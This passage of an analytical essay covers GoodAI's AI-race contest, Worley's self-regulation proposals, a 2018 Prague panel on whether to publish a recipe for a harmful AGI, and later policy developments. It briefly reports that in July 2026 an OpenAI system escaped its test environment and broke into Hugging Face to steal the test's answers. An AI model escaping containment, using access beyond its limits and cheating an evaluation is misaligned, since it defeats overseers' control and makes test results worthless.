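If both companies keep an agreement to work carefully, they finish together and each earns $1 trillion. If one secretly races instead, it earns $3 trillion. If its rival is racing, a company earns $1 trillion by racing too but loses $1 trillion by working carefully. Racing is therefore $2 trillion better in either case. Two racing companies also tie, so they earn as much as two careful ones. But racing endangers the rest of humanity, and the companies leave that danger out of their calculations.

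The penalty for racing has to be more than $2 trillion to change the result. Worley suggested combining several measures in case one failed: inspections, fines written into contracts, public condemnation, sharing of discoveries and the forced shutdown of any AGI that a company built outside the agreement.

It is hard to imagine a voluntary body imposing anything on that scale, because a company that expected to win could refuse to join, or leave when the rules began to hurt it. Worley accepted much of this objection. He wrote that governments might need to enforce some of the measures and that armed forces might also be in the race, so the body might have to work with an international organisation such as the United Nations. He still saw a place for self-regulation because an industry body could act faster and with fewer political complications.

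Worley also worried that the body could give a false impression of safety, take money and effort away from technical research, or become a "guild" that kept out qualified people. He thought it would do more good than harm if well run. The worry about excluding qualified people also applies to Stuttard and Slabukho's proposal, if their guild was to decide who could work on AI. Without that power, a guild would have trouble disciplining members who ignored its rules. Worley named ten organisations that could take on his plan, including the Partnership on AI, CSER and the Future of Life Institute.

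### The verdict and the missing round

The judges concluded that no entry offered a complete, robust solution to all the dangers of a race. This is not surprising, since the contest had invited partial answers and tools for analysis, and none of its five criteria measured robustness. An entry could win by being original, ethical and practical without anyone checking whether it would still work if a developer was determined to cheat.

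Rosa described the contest as a first stage, meant to gather ideas. He said the next round would probably set concrete targets and test how robust the solutions were. That round apparently never took place, since "Solving the AI Race" is the last one GoodAI lists. GoodAI's page about the rounds also includes a grants programme and the Cambridge-led Animal-AI Olympics, but lists them as collaborations rather than rounds.

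Yampolskiy invited the contest's winners to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing* on coordination and strategy for artificial superintelligence. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green's article appeared in the journal in February 2019. Worley posted his paper, which referred to other work in "this special issue", in October 2018 and revised it the following month. The special issue later came out as a book, *Artificial Superintelligence*, which describes coordination as urgent and argues that there was still time to shape how AI would develop.

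### Self-regulation and law in late 2026

Six American AI companies have since adopted some of what Worley proposed. The voluntary accord they signed in September 2026 includes audits, which resemble his inspections. But a company that doubts its rivals' promises will want to know what happens to those who break them, and a voluntary accord does little to stop companies from breaking their promises when trillions of dollars are at stake.

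Developers themselves have recognised the problem. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answers. Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies then wanted the government to step in. According to experts, no company could credibly slow down alone without risking losing ground to less cautious rivals. The careful company in Worley's example faces the same predicament. Turchin and Denkenberger had expected governments to impose emergency regulation only after a frightening warning, though they had imagined something far worse, such as AI crashing aircraft into nuclear power plants.

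Binding federal law has been slower. In December 2026 Transformer described three major proposals in the US Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, providing some of the state enforcement that Worley thought his plan might need.

The idea of treating AI engineering as a profession has also come up again. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported that a group of scientists had called for ethical norms for AI engineers like those for doctors and lawyers. The 2026 accord puts the responsibility on companies rather than on engineers.

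## What was said at the conference about the race and about safety

Five of the contest's prize winners came to Prague for the "AI Race and Societal Impacts" panel on 24 August 2018, where nine invited speakers joined them. GoodAI did not name the five winners. Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?* places Alexey Turchin on the panel, and Gordon Worley mentions speaking there in his *HLAI 2018 Field Report* (2018).

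| Speaker | Post at the time |
|---|---|
| Tak Lo | Partner at the start-up investor Zeroth.ai |
| Alison Lowndes | NVIDIA, the chipmaker (post not given) |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive director of CSER, Cambridge |
| Irakli Beridze | Senior strategy and policy adviser at UNICRI, the United Nations' crime and justice research institute |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Associate professor at the University of Louisville |
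| Virginia Dignum | Associate professor at Delft University of Technology |
| Yolanda Lannquist | AI policy researcher at the Future Society's AI Initiative, Harvard Kennedy School |
| Hava Siegelmann | Programme manager at DARPA |
| Tyson Barker | Programme director and fellow at the Aspen Institute Germany |

The job positions given here come from GoodAI, except for the name of Lo's firm, which comes from Futurism. Futurism also describes Beridze as the head of UNICRI's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics.

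Unlike the Tokyo workshop, the panel included official speakers, from DARPA and the United Nations. Many of the other speakers were people GoodAI already knew. Ó hÉigeartaigh had attended both workshops, Yampolskiy and Dignum had judged the contest, and Lo worked at the same firm as another judge. Researchers from Google DeepMind, Facebook and Microsoft spoke elsewhere at the conference, but GoodAI lists none of them on this panel. Some of the people trying to build AGI may have been at AGI-2018's technical talks, which were held that morning and afternoon.

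There is no full recording of the session, only a selection of videos. Futurism's article covers the last question and includes answers from five people out of up to 14. It does not include what a DARPA manager or a UN official thought of the winning proposals, which would have been the best evidence of whether anyone in power might act on them.

### Should anyone publish a recipe for a harmful AGI?

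An audience member asked what a scientist should do after working out how to build an AGI that was evil, or that could serve only malicious purposes. The scientist could publish the method, patent it to stop others from using it, or keep it secret.

Siegelmann said to publish at once. She had told Futurism earlier that no technology is evil, though people may misuse it, and that if everyone had the algorithm, somebody might find a good use for it. The questioner added that no good could ever come of this AGI only after she had answered. She therefore answered an easier question than the others faced, and the article does not record whether she changed her mind.

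Beridze answered, "Don't publish it!" Turchin compared the AGI to a grenade, which nobody should hand to a small child but a trained soldier might be trusted with. Lo offered to buy it, which would relieve the scientist of the moral burden. The audience laughed, and he was probably at least half joking. The panel ended with Ó hÉigeartaigh siding with Beridze and saying that scientists have to think about the effects of what they share.

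Siegelmann's argument is good for most research, because few discoveries have no good use at all and the discoverer may be the wrong person to judge. Once the questioner had ruled out good uses, the main remaining reason to publish was that it might help people defend themselves. But a warning could do much of that without explaining how to reproduce the discovery. A scientist in doubt also has a reason to wait, because publication can't be undone.

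Keeping a dangerous discovery secret works only until somebody else makes the same discovery, which may not take long in a race between teams with similar ideas. A scientist who tells nobody also has no way to find out whether the discovery is really dangerous. And a company could call a result dangerous just to keep its lead, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was being honest.

The remaining option is Turchin's middle course of restricted access. Trusted people could study a dangerous algorithm to learn how to detect or stop it, so the grenade comparison is better than Futurism suggested when it objected that a grenade kills whoever pulls the pin and that a responsible use is hard to see. Choosing whom to trust is the harder problem. Each side in a race will think its own people are the ones to trust, and if the scientist sells to the highest bidder, as in Lo's joke, nobody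 has checked the buyer.

The Russian International Affairs Council's *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the conference's themes, makes a different case for openness. It warns of an arms race in autonomous weapons, and of an economy in which automation lets a minority control production and shuts most people out. Its author, who founded the personal AI agent project Aigents, wanted more open-source AI and independent audits of decision-making algorithms, and offered Aigents as an example of the right approach. Openness here is meant to remedy the second harm GoodAI described, that a few people keep the benefits. The argument makes sense for useful systems, and someone could accept it and still agree with Beridze about the evil one.

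### An easier case than an evil AGI

The choice is easier when a dangerous discovery also has a good use. Suppose two AI companies each find a weakness in a code that protects the internet. They could warn the public, give the details to a government and keep the method secret.

That would combine Ó hÉigeartaigh's answer with Turchin's. An attack on a code shows people what to replace, and if a safer code already exists, the attack has to stay secret only until enough users have switched. Nobody on the panel offered a similar alternative that people could switch to if an evil AGI existed.

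Secrecy would still carry risks. If two companies could find the weakness separately, a third might too. Outsiders could not check the claim and would have to trust whichever official body had seen the details. And a government that learns how to break other people's codes may want to use that knowledge against its enemies.

The companies could publish the attacks they found that posed little danger to systems in current use and withhold the more dangerous ones. This rule is more workable than always publishing or never publishing, but it depends on someone judging the danger correctly beforehand.

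Neither company would lose much ground in the race to build better AI by withholding an attack on a code. Agreeing to withhold a method for making their own models stronger would be a harder test.

### Safety in the rest of the programme

On Saturday 25 August, the day after the panel, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a talk called *Connecting the near- and long-term challenges of Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Near-term challenges usually mean the harms of existing systems, such as bias, and long-term ones the dangers of AGI. People who work on one often regard the other as a distraction, whereas his title implies that the two are connected. In January 2019 he spoke about the race again, in a talk on "racing and cooperating" at a Future of Life Institute conference in Puerto Rico. The programme in Gronlund (2019), *Beneficial AGI 2019*, includes five of the 14 people from GoodAI's Tokyo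 workshop, so some of the same people continued the discussion after GoodAI's contest had ended.

The Prague conference also had a panel on beneficial AI, and a video of it survives. Rosa's account includes a photograph of the closing session with an "AI Safety panel" on stage. This may be the same panel, but Rosa does not name its members in the caption.

At the AGI conference, most of the work on safety and ethics appeared in a one-hour poster session on the Wednesday. Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester proposed a mixture of strategies for "self-aware" superintelligent systems. One was red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults. Another was for people to become more self-aware, since developers cannot give a machine human values without first working out what humans really want. The session also included Andrej Dameski's ethical framework and Anton Kolonin's model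 of AI driven by empathy.

GoodAI's Olga Afanasjeva also thought it most important to teach an AGI human values and to make its design safe from the start. She told Velinger that developers should test the system in a sealed environment, much as carmakers test self-driving cars before letting them onto the street, and that they could add emergency shutdown buttons. The escape of an OpenAI system during a test in July 2026 supports her view that a sealed environment is not enough.

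### The danger of not building it

Tomas Mikolov, the Facebook researcher who had helped oversee the first round of GoodAI's contest, said on the Saturday that "maybe not achieving AI is the danger for humanity," according to Futurism's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Could Run The World Better Than Humans Ever Could*. He argued that people are bad at foreseeing what will happen in 20 or 30 years, and have cut down rainforests without knowing or caring what it would do to the planet. He suggested that a much cleverer AI, working closely with people, might help them avoid future disasters.

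Jan Romportl of the Czech AI Startup Incubator had taken a similar view before the conference, and was blunter about the risk. He told journalists that intelligence and values are independent, so nobody could guarantee that an AGI would be friendly. Technický týdeník quoted him as saying that humanity should still take the chance, because AGI might be the only way to solve problems that threaten human existence.

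Both men had a point about the harm of never building AGI, but someone who wants to slow a race proposes only to build it a few years later. To justify hurrying, they would have to show that a disaster was coming soon, that AGI could prevent it and that a rushed AGI would be safe enough to try. Mikolov himself guessed that human-level AI would take 50 years, which is too long to help with anything due in the next 20 or 30.

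Futurism thought he was probably in the minority, because many other speakers feared that people would misuse AI. Most panellists at the conference agreed that governments, companies and universities should set up rules and regulators before they needed them. But Futurism's *Why Should We Bother Building Human-Level AI?* shows how attractive the goal was to those working on it. Two of them gave reasons that didn't depend on being first. In a round of quick answers, mostly for fun, Ben Goertzel said that only superhuman AI had more potential to do good than human-level AI. Ryota Kanai, who had hosted the Tokyo workshop, wanted to build it "to understand ourselves".

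The conference's investment panel wanted governments to pay for AGI, according to Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest*. Venture capitalists expect their money back within five to ten years, and the six panellists thought AGI was too far off for that. Although Lo had offered to buy the evil AGI, he said that general AI appealed to his intellect much more than to his judgement as an investor. None of the panellists had a concrete plan for spending public money, though some suggested that governments give it to private managers like themselves.

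Public funding does not have to speed up a race. A government could require safety work, or fund a joint international project like the one in Ehrik Aldana's essay. But the investors wanted public funding so that AGI would arrive sooner, and Futurism's reporter worried that the United States was spending too little to ensure that the strongest AGI would emerge there. A government persuaded by that argument would be spending money to win the race, though in the end the money came from private companies.

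### Worley's account of the week

Worley, a safety researcher, went to the conference in Prague, where most attendees were trying to build AGI. He liked them but found their work threatening. Most people he talked to either did not work on safety or thought AGI needed only the same caution as any other engineering work. Worley attributed this to their not having thought deeply about safety and to the difficulty of accepting an idea that would disrupt their life's work.

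He based this on dozens of conversations at a conference of over 500 people, where he soon became known as a "safety guy". Those conversations show that the attitude was common there, but he was guessing at the reasons for it. A researcher might have thought hard about the question and concluded that AGI was too distant to need special precautions, or that nobody could design useful precautions yet.

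One researcher told Worley that he faced the panel's question himself. He had an idea that he thought could take AI in a dangerous direction, and did not know whether to publish it or keep it secret. Worley sent him to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Worley had the same difficulty with his notes from the talks. He kept most of them to himself in case they sped up work on AGI, and shared only points he thought had less than a 5% chance of giving someone a dangerous idea that they would otherwise have had later or not at all.

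He proposed a "sink" for dangerous research, a trusted body to which anyone could bring a worrying idea. Cybersecurity and biomedicine already had standard procedures that could serve as models. He suggested that MIRI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute could host the body, and thought it would have to keep showing the people building AI that it was useful.

Readers of Worley's report on LessWrong raised several difficulties. The writer of the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of safety research, asked what would count as dangerous. The writer argued that almost all AI research does more for general AI than for safety, and that it seemed wrong to call it all dangerous when it could do so much good. Worley replied that researchers would decide for themselves which ideas to bring. His example of a clear case was a method for an AI to improve itself repeatedly without going out of control.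 Letting researchers decide makes the sink easier to run, but it would miss the people who worried Worley most, those who saw no danger in their work.

Another reader asked what would happen after a researcher had made contact. Worley did not know. The body might advise publishing without certain details, keeping the idea secret, or destroying all trace of it. He thought the main benefit would be that researchers no longer had to face such decisions alone. That would help, but a body that holds a collection of dangerous ideas also needs good security and has to last a long time, and research organizations can close, as the Future of Humanity Institute did in 2024.

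A third objection was that an outside consultant cannot add safety as a separate part, because an AI's choice of actions is the whole AI. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell has put it, nobody studies "bridges that don't fall down" separately from bridges. Worley answered that most people at the conference were closer to studying mortar. Mortar affects whether a bridge is safe, but its inventor may have little to say about the finished bridge. He agreed that the field needed to change its culture.

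Rosa also replied, agreeing that many AI researchers ignored safety partly or completely, usually because they had not spent enough time on it. He said that in recent years he had found it possible to "turn" them, and that most quickly saw how things could go wrong once they learned more. He did not comment on the sink or say whether GoodAI would send its dangerous ideas to one. Another commenter, who ran a local safety group, was less hopeful and had heard people say they would start an AGI laboratory and think about safety when they got close.

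### What the attendees believed about deep learning

Worley took some comfort from the technical talks. He reported that nearly everyone at the conference agreed that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, lacked some key ingredients for AGI. He concluded that deep learning did not seem to be on the path to AGI and that new approaches would have to come first. Goertzel thought less invention was needed, because he believed researchers already had the core algorithms and only had to connect them in new ways.

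Their forecasts varied widely. GoodAI and Goertzel's company SingularityNET polled the attendees, and 37% thought human-level AI would arrive within 10 years, while another 28% thought it would take 20. Only 2% thought it would never exist. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) also collected the speakers' views. Beridze saw "absolutely no indication" that AGI was near, Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it might come within 50 years, and Rosa was confident that it could happen any day. Asked for a date in another light-hearted round, Goertzel chose 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and promised to delay AGI until then for the party. Kanai said 2030, and Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs said between 20 and 2,000 years.

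Since then deep learning has gone much further than most of them expected. The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are still large neural networks, though their designs and training methods were new or unknown in 2018. According to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, these systems increasingly help build their successors.

The sceptics were right that the deep learning of their day lacked something. The Russian International Affairs Council's review lists abilities that most experts thought AI still needed. One was learning from a few examples, which language models now do routinely. Another was coping with situations unlike those in training, where models have improved but still fall short. Worley wrongly expected that the missing pieces would have to come from outside deep learning, so he thought there was more time than there was. He still urged his readers to start on the sink and the change of culture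 before the next conference, which he expected in 2020.
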